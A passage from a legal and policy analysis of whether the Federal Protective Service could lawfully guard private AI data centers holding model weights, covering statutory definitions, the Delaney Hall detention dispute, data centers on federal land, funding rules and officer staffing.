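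The contractor sentence could still have an effect under this reading, even though a building that a contractor owns or rents is not the government's. Suppose a contractor rents an office to process benefit claims for an agency, and a dozen of the agency's own employees work there. The government has no lease, so the first sentence of the definition does not cover the office. The contractor sentence does, and the government arguably occupies at least the rooms where its employees work.

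The two tests give different results for three kinds of data center.

| Test | Commercial AI developer | Developer with some federal contracts | Building run only for one civilian agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a contractor acquire it solely for federal work? | No | No, except perhaps a separate hall | Yes, if that was the original purpose |
| Is the work nonmilitary? | Does not arise | Depends on the contract | Yes |
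| Does an agency direct the work? | No | Usually not | Probably |
| Is it a "Federal facility"? | No | Only the separate hall, at most | Probably |
| Is it also "Federal property"? | No | Only where the government occupies space | Only if the government occupies it and the Secretary is responsible for protecting it |

(The table uses the narrow reading of "secured", under which that word adds nothing here.)

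A developer with federal contracts could try to qualify for FPS protection by acquiring a separate hall for one agency's work and keeping commercial customers out of it. If agency staff worked in the hall, FPS might be able to protect it and the copy of the model weights inside. But the developer would presumably keep copies of the same weights in other buildings for its commercial customers, and a thief could target one of those buildings instead.

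The case for Federal Protective Service protection is strongest for a building run only for one civilian agency, though it is still uncertain if no federal employees work inside. The agency could argue that it occupies the building through its contractor, but section 1315 does not list contractors as part of the federal government. The argument would be stronger if the agency decided who could enter and controlled every room.

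### The dispute at Delaney Hall

Private immigration detention centers are a useful comparison because companies own some of them but hold people there for the federal government. One is Delaney Hall, a 1,000-bed center in Newark, New Jersey. According to WHYY's *Newark mayor sues New Jersey’s top federal prosecutor*, the GEO Group, a private prison company, owns and operates the center and won a 15-year contract for it. The contract is with ICE.

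On May 9, 2025, federal agents arrested Newark's mayor, Ras Baraka, when he tried to join members of Congress on a visit. Prosecutors charged him with a state trespassing offense on property under federal jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newark Mayor Faces 30 Days in Jail, $500 Fine Over ICE Protest* (2025).

Federal prosecutors can borrow a state offense in this way only on land under exclusive or concurrent federal jurisdiction, so they had to explain how a company's building qualified. The criminal complaint relied on GEO's contract with ICE. In a passage reproduced in emptywheel's *LaMonica McIver and Schrodinger's Baraka* (2025), a legal affairs blog post, prosecutors asserted that because of the contract the building "has been acquired for the use of the United States" and was under federal jurisdiction.

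That argument was weak. Under 40 U.S.C. 3112, the federal government normally has to accept jurisdiction over land formally, for example by filing a notice with the state's governor. Until it does, the law conclusively presumes that it has not accepted. A contract with a prison company is not such a notice. Prosecutors might have had other evidence of federal jurisdiction, but the quoted passage relies only on the contract.

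Baraka's lawyers planned to argue that federal agents had no jurisdiction to arrest him there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newark Mayor Baraka Could Face July Trial in Trespassing Case* (2025). Ten days after the arrest, the U.S. attorney for New Jersey announced that her office would drop the charge "for the sake of moving forward" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A judge criticized the hasty arrest and quick dismissal, but the dismissal left the question of jurisdiction open.

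Part 139 was not yet in force when agents arrested the mayor. Its trespass rule does not require exclusive or concurrent jurisdiction, so prosecutors in a similar case today could avoid the problem with the contract. They would still have to prove that Delaney Hall was federal property. The sentence about contractors might not help them much, because the building was a prison that had recently become an immigration center, and GEO may not have acquired it solely for ICE.

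GEO has since made an argument that would help the government. In June 2026 it told a federal court that only ICE controls access to an immigration detention center in New Jersey, according to Setty's *GEO Says Only ICE Controls NJ Detention Center Access* (2026). State health inspectors had allegedly been unable to get full access. Adlin's *GEO Says ICE, Not Contractor, Blocked Wash. Facility Access* (2026) reports that GEO took the same position about a center in Washington state.

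If ICE decides who may enter, it can fairly claim to occupy the building jointly with GEO. But GEO had an obvious reason to say that ICE controls entry, since GEO was trying to avoid liability for keeping inspectors out. Controlling entry is also only part of occupying a building, and a court would want to know which rooms ICE staff use and who directs the work inside.

Local arrangements can be quite different. *California Town Lets Private ICE Detention Centers Police Themselves* (Urevich, 2026) reports that police in McFarland, California, do not answer calls at two ICE detention centers that GEO runs there. GEO owns at least one of them, Golden State Annex, according to an ICE inspection letter (2020). A 2024 agreement between GEO and the city makes GEO's staff, who are not sworn police, responsible for detaining suspects and processing evidence from arrests. If GEO calls in city officers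 for anything short of a critical incident, it must pay for their time.

An immigration lawyer told Urevich that he tried to report a beating at Golden State Annex and that a police supervisor refused to send anyone. A federal contract therefore does not guarantee that any police force will treat a private building as its responsibility. It is unclear what role, if any, FPS plays at the two centers.

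Federal officers work at some of these places. According to Boyette (2026, *Man charged with threatening to kill ICE officer*), ICE officers controlled crowds outside Delaney Hall during protests in May 2026. Prosecutors charged a man with threatening to kill an ICE officer and the officer's family, Boyette reports. State police helped the local police. The federal charge depended on whom the man had allegedly threatened, so prosecutors did not need to show that the building was federal property.

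No ruling makes the privately owned Delaney Hall federal property, even though the building serves a federal agency and has federal officers outside. An AI developer with mostly commercial customers would have a much harder time getting such a ruling.

### Private data centers on government land

In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and power projects: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on unused land at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, Robins in Georgia, and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey.

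Neither announcement gave any company a right to build. A developer would first have to win a competition and sign a lease, and some of the plans may have changed since 2025.

In a typical arrangement of this kind, the government keeps ownership of the land and the company owns what it builds there, at least until the lease ends. Section 1315 lists grounds separately from buildings, so the grounds would count as property "owned" by the government even though the company owns the building, the servers and the model weights. The section also protects people on federal property, which would include the company's employees in the server building because it stands on federal land.

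The government still owns land that it leases to a company, even if the company has exclusive use of it for the length of the lease. The company could object that this ownership is only formal, but Part 139 provides for private tenants on federal property. It exempts businesses that lease commercial space in federal buildings from its general ban on selling and soliciting. They would not need the exemption if their space stopped being federal property when they leased it. The comparison is imperfect, because the government owns those buildings as well as the ground.

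Even though the government owns the land, officers would ordinarily need the company's consent, a warrant or an emergency to enter the server building. If an intruder smashed a server, the federal law against damaging government property would not apply, because the server would be private property.

Prosecutors might still be able to bring a federal charge based on the state's trespass or burglary law. They can do this on land under exclusive or concurrent federal jurisdiction, which includes some military and Energy Department land. Jurisdiction can differ between two parcels on the same site, so the company would have to check the records for its own parcel.

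The building would probably not be a "Federal facility". Federal land can count under the first sentence of the definition only if federal employees or contractor workers regularly occupy it. Executive Order 14111 defines a contractor worker as someone who works for an agency under a contract and needs access to the government's space, information or other assets. Engineers who run a commercial model on leased land do not fit that description.

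The definition of "Federal facility" also excludes public domain land, expressly including buildings on it, and withdrawn land. Public domain land is mostly western land that the federal government has held since it acquired the territory. Withdrawn land is land the government has set aside for a particular purpose. Much of Idaho National Laboratory stands on withdrawn land, while the government took most of Oak Ridge and Savannah River from private owners. A company could therefore rely on the exclusion at many places in Idaho but generally not at the other two sites.

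The definition of "Federal property" does not contain these exclusions, so a data center's grounds could be federal property even if its building is not a federal facility. The trespass rule could then apply even if the rules on entrance inspections did not.

### Why another force would usually guard the site

FPS would not necessarily protect a site just because the federal government owns the land. Section 1315 preserves the authority of every other federal law enforcement agency, and the agencies that own the likely sites have their own guards. The Department of Energy, for example, has armed protective forces under the Atomic Energy Act.

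The Defense Department has had a separate law since 2015. *Protection of buildings, grounds, property, and persons*, 10 U.S.C. 2672, requires the Secretary of Defense to protect property "under the jurisdiction, custody, or control" of the department, along with the people on that property. Leased land on a base should normally meet that test because the department keeps jurisdiction over it. The company's building is less certain to meet it because the company has custody of the building and runs it day to day.

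Defense officers can receive nearly the same powers as FPS officers, but only civilian personnel may work outside the property. The Secretary of Defense must also decide that each category of officers needs each power and that the right training is available.

Unlike section 1315, the defense law expressly allows designations by position, installation or category. This difference gives some support to the inspector general's view of the 2020 FPS memoranda, since Congress explicitly granted a power to designate groups when it wanted to. The support is limited because Congress passed the defense law 13 years after it rewrote section 1315.

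The two laws overlap more than their different coverage suggests. Section 2672 preserves the Secretary of Homeland Security's power to protect other agencies' facilities when they are off a military installation. Read alone, that could leave the protection of everything on a base to the Defense Department, but another subsection provides that nothing in the law restricts the Secretary's authority under the Homeland Security Act. If a civilian agency rented a room in a private data center on a base, the Defense Department and FPS could both claim a role in protecting it.

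In practice, whether FPS guards a site would probably depend on whether the agency that holds the land asks for FPS officers under section 1315(d). An Air Force base with its own police has little reason to ask. Even if FPS guarded a site at first, the Secretary could delegate its protection to someone else.

Suppose the company's campus stood on leased land inside an Air Force base. The armed man might already have committed a federal offense by climbing the fence. Under 18 U.S.C. 1382, a person who enters a military installation for a purpose that the law or a lawful regulation prohibits faces up to six months in jail. In United States v. Apel (2014), the Supreme Court held that this law could apply even on part of a base where the public had a right to use a road, because the commander still had authority over the land. A long lease to a company gives up more control than a road does,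 so the man's lawyer could argue that Apel does not cover the campus.

A designated Defense Department officer who saw the intruder enter could probably arrest him, and so could an FPS officer who was lawfully on duty there. But an FPS officer is more likely to be on duty there if the campus stands on land that GSA holds and FPS protects. Climbing the fence could then violate Part 139's rule against entering closed areas of federal property, and the officer could arrest him there, before he reached the weights.

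## Bringing a private building in by official designation

Section 1315 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security designate people, but it contains no procedure for designating buildings. An order naming a company's campus as a protected site would therefore have no effect on its own. The Secretary would need to rely on another provision, and the best candidate is a catch-all phrase at the end of the list of officers' powers. That phrase might let the Secretary send federal officers to the campus in an emergency, but it probably would not let them stay for long.

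Congress has written procedures for choosing facilities when it wanted them. Cline told the Senate that in 2018 Congress gave FPS and three other parts of the department the power to track, disrupt and seize threatening drones. As passed, that law has the Secretary identify facilities at high risk from drones, but each facility must also relate to a listed mission, which for FPS is protecting property under section 1315(a). A private campus outside section 1315 would therefore not qualify for FPS drone protection either.

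### Lending officers to another agency

Under subsection (d), the Secretary can lend ("detail") officers to another federal agency to protect property. The U.S. Code sets three conditions: the agency's head must ask, the agency must have charge or control of the property, and the government must own or occupy it. The Secretary can apply the department's own rules there, or the two agencies can agree in writing to use the host agency's rules and authority.

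The Secretary of Commerce could not validly request FPS officers for the company's campus, even out of concern about theft by a foreign government. Commerce regulates exports of advanced chips, which may fill the server halls, but regulating what an owner does with its property does not give an agency charge of that property. The request would also fail because the government neither owns nor occupies the campus. An agency with staff in a rented hall could make a valid request, but only for that hall.

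The company cannot make the request, and neither can a governor or a mayor. Subsection (d) also lets the Secretary use the services of state and local police, with their consent, when that is economical and in the public interest. That provision is little help to a company that wants federal officers, and local police can already act on its campus.

### Handing a building to another agency

Congress came closest to addressing individual buildings in a provision it passed with the 2002 text. The provision, which the U.S. Code prints below section 1315, lets the Secretary delegate authority for the protection of "specific buildings" to another federal agency after deciding that a building's protection requires it.

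The provision lets the Secretary delegate only responsibilities that the Secretary's department already has. If FPS guards a laboratory and the agency inside has its own police, the Secretary can delegate the building's protection to that agency. But an order delegating the campus's protection to the Department of Energy would transfer nothing, because the Secretary's department was never responsible for the campus. The company could not receive the authority for its own guards either, because it is not a federal agency.

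The department has insisted on this responsibility even with other agencies. According to the IRS's *Security Guard and Explosive Detector Dog Services and Programs* (2020), part of its internal manual, FPS notified the IRS in January 2016 that authority over protective services at buildings GSA owns or leases belongs to the department. The IRS had to obtain those services through FPS and transferred its guard services in phases. The notice concerned buildings the department already had a duty to protect, which are the only ones whose protection the Secretary can delegate.

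### The power to carry out "other activities"

Subsection (b)(2)(F) lets designated officers carry out "such other activities for the promotion of homeland security as the Secretary may ...". A Secretary who relied on it would prescribe an activity, such as guarding AI sites that foreign agents might attack, and assign officers to it, without having to call the campus federal property.

The first argument for such an order is that Congress did not limit the "other activities" power to property that the government owns or occupies. It wrote that limit into most of section 1315, including the power to investigate, which is listed just before the "other activities" power. If courts presume that Congress had a reason for omitting "secured" from the later subsections, they should presume the same about this omission.

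The 2002 Act's counterterrorism purpose also helps, since an armed raid on a private site could be a terrorist attack. The officers could carry guns and make arrests there, because an activity the Secretary prescribes is presumably an official duty.

### Disasters and special events

Supporters could point out that FPS already works away from its usual buildings. Cline listed security at disaster deployments and major events among its duties. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Had Authority to Deploy Federal Law Enforcement Officers* (2021) describes FPS's Rapid Protection Force as a team for terrorist threats, critical incidents, special events, natural disasters and surge operations. Some of the largest events, such as presidential nominating conventions, take place in arenas that the federal government does not own. Supporters could argue that if FPS officers can help protect a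 convention hall, they should be able to help protect a privately owned compute facility.

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets the President direct agencies to help states by using the authority they already have, so a disaster declaration does not give FPS new police powers. Officers at a disaster may also spend much of their time protecting relief offices, which the government occupies.

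The biggest events have stronger legal support. When the President decides that an event is nationally significant, the Secret Service can help plan and carry out its security. 18 U.S.C. 1752 makes it a federal crime to knowingly enter a restricted area at such an event without lawful authority, even on private property. This is probably the nearest existing model for protecting a private building by official designation. It could apply to the campus if the company hosted a summit of world leaders, but the protection would end with the summit because running a data center all year is not an event.

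The department gives many smaller events a Special Event Assessment Rating, which helps it decide how much support to offer. The rating does not create a federal crime or an arrest power.

Cline did not say that any of this work depends on the "other activities" power. He also mentioned that FPS helped the Capitol Police on January 6, 2021, but the Capitol belongs to the government, so that deployment is weak evidence of whether FPS can guard private buildings.

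### Why the power is probably narrower

Only designated officers have the "other activities" power, and the Secretary designates them for duty connected with protecting federal property. That limit would mean almost nothing if the Secretary could then assign them to anything that promotes homeland security. The Secretary could designate an officer to protect a courthouse and then assign her to guard a private oil refinery. It makes more sense to read the power as covering additional tasks that support officers' work at federal buildings, such as training federal employees to respond to a gunman.

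When FPS tried to designate officers from other agencies in 2020, the director's memoranda limited each designation to law enforcement "on the federal property assigned to you by FPS", according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. An officer designated in those terms could not rely on the designation at a private campus. The Secretary could issue a broader one, but the objection about the refinery could then be raised against it.

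Judges also usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific items before it. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services (2021). The government had banned many evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic under a public health law that allowed inspections, fumigation and "other measures" to stop disease from spreading. The Court found the ban almost certainly unlawful because the listed measures acted directly on disease, while the ban did so only indirectly and intruded on a subject that states normally regulate.

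The comparison helps opponents of the order, but section 1315 has a different kind of list, made up mostly of general police powers such as carrying firearms and serving warrants. The common feature might therefore be police work, which includes guarding a data center. In Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons (2008), the Court refused to narrow the phrase "any other law enforcement officer" just because customs and excise officers came before it.

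A court would probably be more concerned about the consequences. Much as under the broad reading of "secured", the Secretary could post armed federal officers at any private site whose owner agreed, without the state's consent. Congress is unlikely to have granted that power in the last item of a list about police for federal buildings.

### How the department has used it

According to the Brennan Center's *Inside the Federal Protective Service, Homeland Security’s Domestic Police Force* (2024), FPS policy suggests that the department's general counsel limits "other activities" to those related to protecting federal property. The Brennan Center, which wants Congress to repeal the power, welcomed this narrow interpretation but doubted that it was legally binding. A later general counsel could presumably change it.

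FPS has not always kept to that limit. The Brennan Center also reports that FPS policy allows officers to join terrorism task forces whose work has no connection to federal property. This somewhat supports a broad reading of section 1315, but the FBI runs those task forces, and joining an FBI investigation is very different from guarding a private building.

A 2015 deployment in Baltimore is closer to the data center case. During protests, officials worried about an attack on a private energy provider. FPS sent 400 officers, but it justified the deployment on the grounds that unrest might harm federal facilities. If FPS had thought it could guard the energy company itself, it would have had an obvious reason to say so.

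In the fall of 2025, the department took a much broader view of what FPS could do outside federal property. The Handbasket's *DHS top lawyer says 'no legal barrier' to actions officers can take*, a newsletter report on a leaked memorandum, quotes the acting general counsel, Joseph Mazzara, as writing that the limits on FPS were "the edges of the constitution on one side and necessity on the other". He argued that officers could put up barriers on streets near a federal building or enter a private home blocks away to stop a sniper. But he still required a "reasonable nexus" to protecting federal property, which an attack that threatens only the company's servers does not have.

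FPS similarly requires a connection to a building it protects when federal employees work from home, though the connection can be loose. In a leaflet on threats, the Federal Protective Service (2024) explains that it sometimes investigates crimes against these employees if they typically work at such a building.

The inspector general's 2021 report on Portland listed the "other activities" power without analyzing it, and found that the department could deploy officers there because they were protecting federal facilities. It is unclear whether any court has interpreted the phrase. It is a stronger basis for guarding a private campus than the word "secured", because Congress put no property limit in the phrase itself, but the argument would probably still fail.

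### What the "critical infrastructure" label does

Officials could also call the campus critical infrastructure. Under 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), the term covers physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Whether one developer's server halls meet that test is debatable, since other companies offer similar models. The case would be stronger for a campus that also ran systems for hospitals and banks.

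Labeling a building critical infrastructure gives no one police powers. Private companies own much of the country's critical infrastructure, and the sectors the government recognizes cover shopping malls, farms and chemical plants, so if the label were enough to bring in FPS, its officers could guard private malls.

Cline testified that FPS co-chairs Government Facilities, one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. That sector covers buildings that federal, state, local, tribal or territorial governments own or lease, so it would not include a purely private data center, which probably belongs in the information technology sector. The sector label also does not make FPS the police force for every government building it covers, such as city halls. In a mission statement on an archived web page, FPS described its task as countering threats to "the U.S. Government's critical infrastructure",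 which is much narrower than the nation's critical infrastructure.

The label can still be useful. In 2007 Congress told the department to keep a database of vital assets and a shorter list of the most important ones. A company on that list might get more attention in federal planning, warnings and security advice. Some states also punish trespass more severely at sites their own laws classify as critical infrastructure. Such a law could help the company more than the federal label, because local police could use it to arrest the man at the fence.

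### Presidential orders and accords

Executive Order 14318, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up data center construction, covers permits, financial support and federal land but does not assign FPS to guard the buildings. A later order could declare AI sites protected, but a president can only direct how officials use powers they already have. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

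Executive Order 13933, issued in June 2020, shows how presidents usually deal with this limit. It required three Cabinet members to provide personnel to help protect federal monuments, memorials, statues and property, but, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General, only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". FPS drafted its operation plan for Portland on the day of the order, but DHS's legal authority for the deployment came from section 1315.

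An agreement between the White House and AI companies could do even less to expand police powers. A company can promise to hire more guards or report break-ins. It can also consent to federal officers entering its land, but that consent does not give the officers a federal duty to perform there.

### The campus in an emergency

Suppose the department learns one afternoon that an armed group plans to break into the company's campus that night and take the model weights. The Secretary would have several options.

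| Step | Legal basis | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the company, the FBI and local police, and send FPS staff to advise them | None of this requires police powers | As long as the threat lasts |
| Ask the governor to send state police or the National Guard | State law | As long as the governor agrees |
| Have a federal agency set up an office on the campus, with FPS officers protecting it | Section 1315, because the government occupies the office | As long as the agency really uses it |
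| Send FPS officers to guard the whole campus | The "other activities" power | Until a court or a later Secretary ends it |

Only the last step would assign FPS officers to the server halls, and it has the weakest legal basis. To make that basis as strong as possible, the Secretary should describe the threat in a written order, set an end date and get the company's consent. Each officer would need a designation that covers more than assigned federal property. The Attorney General would also have a say through the guidelines on section 1315 powers.

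Even a valid order would not turn the campus into federal property, so an FPS officer still could not arrest the armed man just for climbing the fence. Officers sent to a data center at a few hours' notice may also never have practiced defending one against an armed team. The inspector general reviewed the records of 63 officers involved in the Portland deployment and found that only seven had training in riot and crowd control, even though that was most of the work.

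The order would probably last through the night, because a judge would be unlikely to rule on it in time. It might last for months if nobody had both a reason and a legal right to challenge it. The company would have agreed to the officers' presence, and a neighbor who merely disliked it would have trouble showing the personal harm that federal courts require. Outside review can also be slow. The department began sending officers to Portland on June 4, 2020, and the inspector general did not issue his alert about their designations until November 2.

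A lawsuit would become more likely once the officers used force or detained someone. That person could sue, and a state that objected to federal police on private land might try to sue as well.

The Secretary's case would also weaken over time. On the first night there is a specific threat, and the local police may be outnumbered. Six months later the officers would look like a permanent guard force for one company, and the Secretary would have had time to ask Congress for the power.

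The eviction ban ended similarly. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left it in place by one vote, and the justice who cast the deciding vote noted that it was due to expire in a few weeks. The government issued a new ban on August 3, and the Court ended it on August 26.

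## Who pays, and how many officers there are

Even with a sound legal basis, FPS would need money and officers to guard the company's campus. The company could easily afford to pay, but FPS has no authority to take its money. FPS has only about 900 officers nationwide, and their usual work has little in common with holding off an armed team.

### Fees from federal agencies

FPS charges the agencies it protects, which pay from their own budgets, and it gets no direct appropriation. The Department of Justice, for example, included FPS charges in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. The legal basis for these charges is 40 U.S.C. 586(c), which lets an agency charge for "space and services" at rates that GSA approves.

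Every protected agency pays a basic fee. According to Cline, FPS calculates it from each building's past workload: the number of calls for service and alarm activations, the number of times a responder goes out to an incident, and the number of guard posts. An office with frequent alarms and several guards therefore pays more than a quiet one. Agencies reimburse FPS for any particular security features they want beyond the basic service.

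If an agency rented one of the 40 halls on the company's campus, the fee it paid FPS would reflect only the calls, dispatches and guard posts in that hall. FPS would collect nothing for answering alarms in the company's other 39 halls.

Fees brought in about $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the White House's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, FPS plans to spend $2.03 billion. About $1.55 billion is for "countermeasures", mostly contract guards, and $481 million is for FPS's own operations. The total is level with the 2026 request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

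Congress also controls what FPS may spend the fees on. The 2026 spending bill makes them available for "necessary expenses related to the protection of federally owned and leased buildings" and for FPS's operations (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 2027 request repeats this wording.

Guarding a private campus does not protect a federally owned or leased building. A government lawyer could argue that the second half of the sentence covers it, because anything FPS does is part of its operations. But spending money on an operation is lawful only if the operation itself is lawful, which here depends on whether section 1315 allows FPS to guard the campus. The Social Security Administration and other agencies would also be paying to guard an AI company.

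FPS expected to end fiscal year 2026 with about $1.1 billion in uncommitted fees. The same spending limits apply to that balance, even if a Secretary wants to send officers to the campus quickly.

### Why the company cannot simply pay

Under Part 139, the Department of Homeland Security may charge "Federal agencies under the Secretary's protection responsibility", a group that does not include AI companies.

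The department wrote that rule and could try to change it, because section 586(c) does not say who may be charged. The U.S. Code defines "space and services" as space, services, quarters, maintenance, repair and other facilities, which are things a landlord provides to the people in a building. A café that rents a room in a federal courthouse might fit that description, but a company that owns its campus does not, because the government is not providing it with a building.

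A neighboring provision in the U.S. Code (2015) lets GSA supply utilities to private firms that occupy surplus federal property or certain defense plants, and keep the payments. It would be odd for Congress to spell out that small exception but leave every agency free to sell police protection.

A second law, 31 U.S.C. 3302(b), requires an official who receives money for the government from any source to deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable, without deducting anything. Unless another law lets the agency keep the money, it goes to the general fund, and the agency cannot spend it without an appropriation. The rule is meant to stop agencies from escaping Congress's control over spending by raising their own revenue.

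If the company sent FPS $10 million for a year of protection, FPS would have to send the money to the Treasury or return it, so its budget for officers would not grow. Section 586(c) makes an exception to the deposit rule by crediting fees to the account that paid for the service. But under the text in FindLaw's *Charges for space and services*, any amount above the actual operating and maintenance costs goes to the Treasury unless another law provides otherwise.

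Two other routes fail for similar reasons. The general user-charge law, 31 U.S.C. 9701, lets agencies charge people for services that benefit them, but it does not let the agencies keep the money. The Economy Act lets federal agencies buy services from each other, but it does not cover private buyers.

The company could not avoid these laws by calling the payment a gift, because a payment that obliges federal officers to guard the payer's building is a purchase. The Homeland Security Act also generally bars the department from accepting donated services or property unless an appropriations act permits it in advance. The department has a gifts account, but the White House lists a balance of only $3 million and expects no new money in it. The company also could not pay the officers directly, because 18 U.S.C. 209 makes it a crime to supplement a federal employee's salary for doing government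 work.

In its budget, FPS recorded $26 million from "non-Federal sources" in fiscal year 2025 and expected $2 million in each of the next two years. These amounts are probably refunds, such as a guard company returning an overpayment, and not fees from private customers. They exactly match another budget line, for money recovered from payments FPS had made in earlier years.

### When private parties may pay for border officers

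Congress has let private parties pay for federal officers at the border. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects people and goods entering the country, has a Reimbursable Services Program under 6 U.S.C. 301. The program began as a small pilot in 2013, and Congress made it permanent in 2016.

If a flight is due to land after the inspection hall closes, the airline or airport can ask CBP for an agreement under the program to keep the hall open. If CBP has the staff, its officers work the extra hours, and the airline or airport reimburses the full cost. The law lets CBP keep the payment and spend it on the service, which is the permission FPS lacks.

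Congress added limits so that paying customers would not push aside everyone else. The payments must buy additional service and may not replace what Congress already funds. CBP may not sign an agreement that would unduly and permanently harm its regular work. At most airports the agreement can cover officers' overtime but not their ordinary salaries, so an airport cannot buy itself a permanent squad of officers. (A separate program does let some facilities pay user fees for CBP inspectors. The Congressional Research Service counts it among CBP's funding sources.)

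Air travelers likewise pay a security fee that helps fund the Transportation Security Administration. The department wants the agency to receive another $1.68 billion a year from that fee, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this would require legislation. So even where private people already pay, the department alone cannot decide how much of the money to use.

CBP's program is only a partial model for data centers. CBP officers must inspect an arriving flight whether or not the airline pays extra, so the agreement changes the officers' hours and number but not their duties. FPS has no existing duty at the company's campus, so it would need new authority to protect the campus as well as to charge for doing so.

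### Counting officers and guards

Published counts of FPS's workforce differ, partly because they come from different dates.

| | November 2023 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FPS law enforcement officers | About 850 (Cline) | Nearly 900 (Department of Homeland Security) |
| Facilities protected | More than 8,500 (Cline) | About 9,000 (GAO) |
| Contract guards | About 17,000 (Cline) | More than 13,000 (GAO) |

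Ordinary hiring or rounding could explain the small difference between the two officer counts. The facility counts may cover slightly different sets of properties. Cline described his 8,500 as buildings that GSA owns or leases and added that FPS also protects other property, while GAO said only that a majority of its 9,000 were under GSA's custody or control.

The guard counts are harder to reconcile. If both are right and count the same thing, the number of guards fell by 4,000, almost a quarter, in about 15 months. Some of the drop may be real, since guard companies were short of staff in 2023, but a loss that large should have caused a crisis that GAO would have described. Cline may have counted everyone qualified to work and GAO only those assigned to posts, though neither explains their method.

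FPS has roughly one officer for every ten facilities, so most federal buildings have no officer on site. Only about 2,500 of the facilities have guards, so many buildings have neither.

FPS does not appear to have published an officer count for 2026. The White House budget shows spending on pay for FPS's permanent staff rising from $151 million in 2026 to $163 million in 2027, about 8 percent. The administration proposed no civilian pay raise for 2027, so FPS probably plans to employ more people, but the pay figures cover support staff as well as officers. *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*, from GovCIO Media, reports that the Secretary told Congress the department lost about 8 percent of its workforce during the recent government shutdowns. If FPS lost the same share, it would be down to about 830 officers. An estimate of 900 is therefore reasonable for late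 2026, though it may be slightly high.

The Secret Service, another force in the department, is growing much faster. It asked for 852 more positions in its 2027 budget, according to Federal News Network's *Secret Service budget request amps up hiring goals* (2026). The requested increase is about as large as the entire FPS officer force.

### Ten posts around the clock

Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 officers working 40 hours each. Ten posts would take 42 officers, nearly 5 percent of a force of 900.

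The real number is higher because officers take leave and go to training. A full-time officer is paid for 2,080 hours a year. If leave, holidays and training take up 380 of them, 1,700 hours remain. Staffing ten posts around the clock takes 87,600 hours a year, which would require about 52 officers, or nearly 6 percent of the force, not counting supervisors. Guarding five campuses this way would take more than a quarter of all FPS officers.

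FPS would have to take those officers from other work. The 900 include investigators and the inspectors who check on contract guards. GAO found that FPS's guard oversight program has been short of staff for years. Moving inspectors to a private campus would mean fewer checks on guards, who already miss about half of the hidden items in tests.

The cost is easier to meet. FPS spent about $245 million on pay and benefits in fiscal year 2025, or about $188,000 for each of its roughly 1,300 officers and support staff. At that rate, 52 officers would cost nearly $10 million a year. Officers may cost more than the average employee, and they would also need vehicles and equipment.

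Contract guards would be cheaper. FPS spent almost $1.7 billion on them in fiscal year 2024. If each guard works about 2,000 hours a year, that is roughly $65 an hour with 13,000 guards, or $50 an hour with 17,000.

| Staff at the ten posts | People needed | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| FPS officers | 52 | $9.8 million in pay and benefits |
| Contract guards | 44 | $4.4 million to $5.7 million |

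A recent contract gives a rough check on these rates. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, reports that FPS awarded a five-year, $78.6 million order for armed guards at the Internal Revenue Service's headquarters in Washington and its center in New Carrollton, Maryland, with work due to start in June 2026. The report gives no hourly rate or number of posts, but at $50 to $65 an hour the money would cover about 27 to 36 posts around the clock. That is believable for two very large offices, especially since many of their posts probably close at night.

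Either sum would be small for a company that spends billions of dollars on a campus. Since the company can already hire its own guards, the extra money for FPS officers would mainly buy federal arrest powers.

### Defending a site against an armed team

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also sets ten as the minimum number of armed people that a commercial nuclear power plant must have on duty at once to respond to an attack. Nuclear plants are a useful comparison because there appears to be no binding federal standard for protecting model weights from an armed assault.

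A plant's operator must prepare for a defined threat: trained and dedicated attackers who may work in several teams, use explosives and have help from an insider. The ten armed responders must be inside the protected area at all times and may not have other duties that would interfere with their response. Each shift practices regularly, and the commission stages mock attacks to test the defense. Most of these responders work for the plant's operator or a security contractor, so a site can have a serious armed defense without federal police.

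How quickly guards arrive matters more than how many there are. Suppose an alarm sounds as attackers cut the company's fence. They need one minute to reach the server building, two to break through the door and three to pull out the machines they want. If armed responders are ten minutes away, the attackers finish four minutes before the responders arrive. The company can post responders closer, add walls and doors that take longer to break, or detect attackers earlier, for example with sensors outside the fence.

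FPS has so few officers for so many buildings that they mostly travel to incidents. In fiscal year 2022, FPS inspected guard posts 58,084 times, according to the Department of Homeland Security. The following year it completed 1,773 building assessments, and its 69 dog teams made 112,169 sweeps for explosives. Officers with this experience would help a company find weak points in its campus, but the work is poor preparation for a gunfight with a trained team of attackers.

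Cline told the Senate that FPS was "more than capable" of dealing with any threat to federal employees, visitors and facilities. An agency director would be expected to say this at a hearing, and the record offers only limited support for it. Besides the Cincinnati attack, GAO lists another attack that FPS's contract guards stopped in Dallas in 2019, but each attacker acted alone, and a team that had studied the site would be much harder to stop.

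FPS can teach its officers new skills when it has a reason to. After the problems in Portland, it developed a course on policing crowds, and more than half of its officers took it in a period of about three months ending in late November 2023. Defending a fixed site would take longer to learn, because the same people have to practice together in the place they are guarding. The Rapid Protection Force, the FPS team for critical incidents, might be the best place to start, though its size and training are not clear from public documents.

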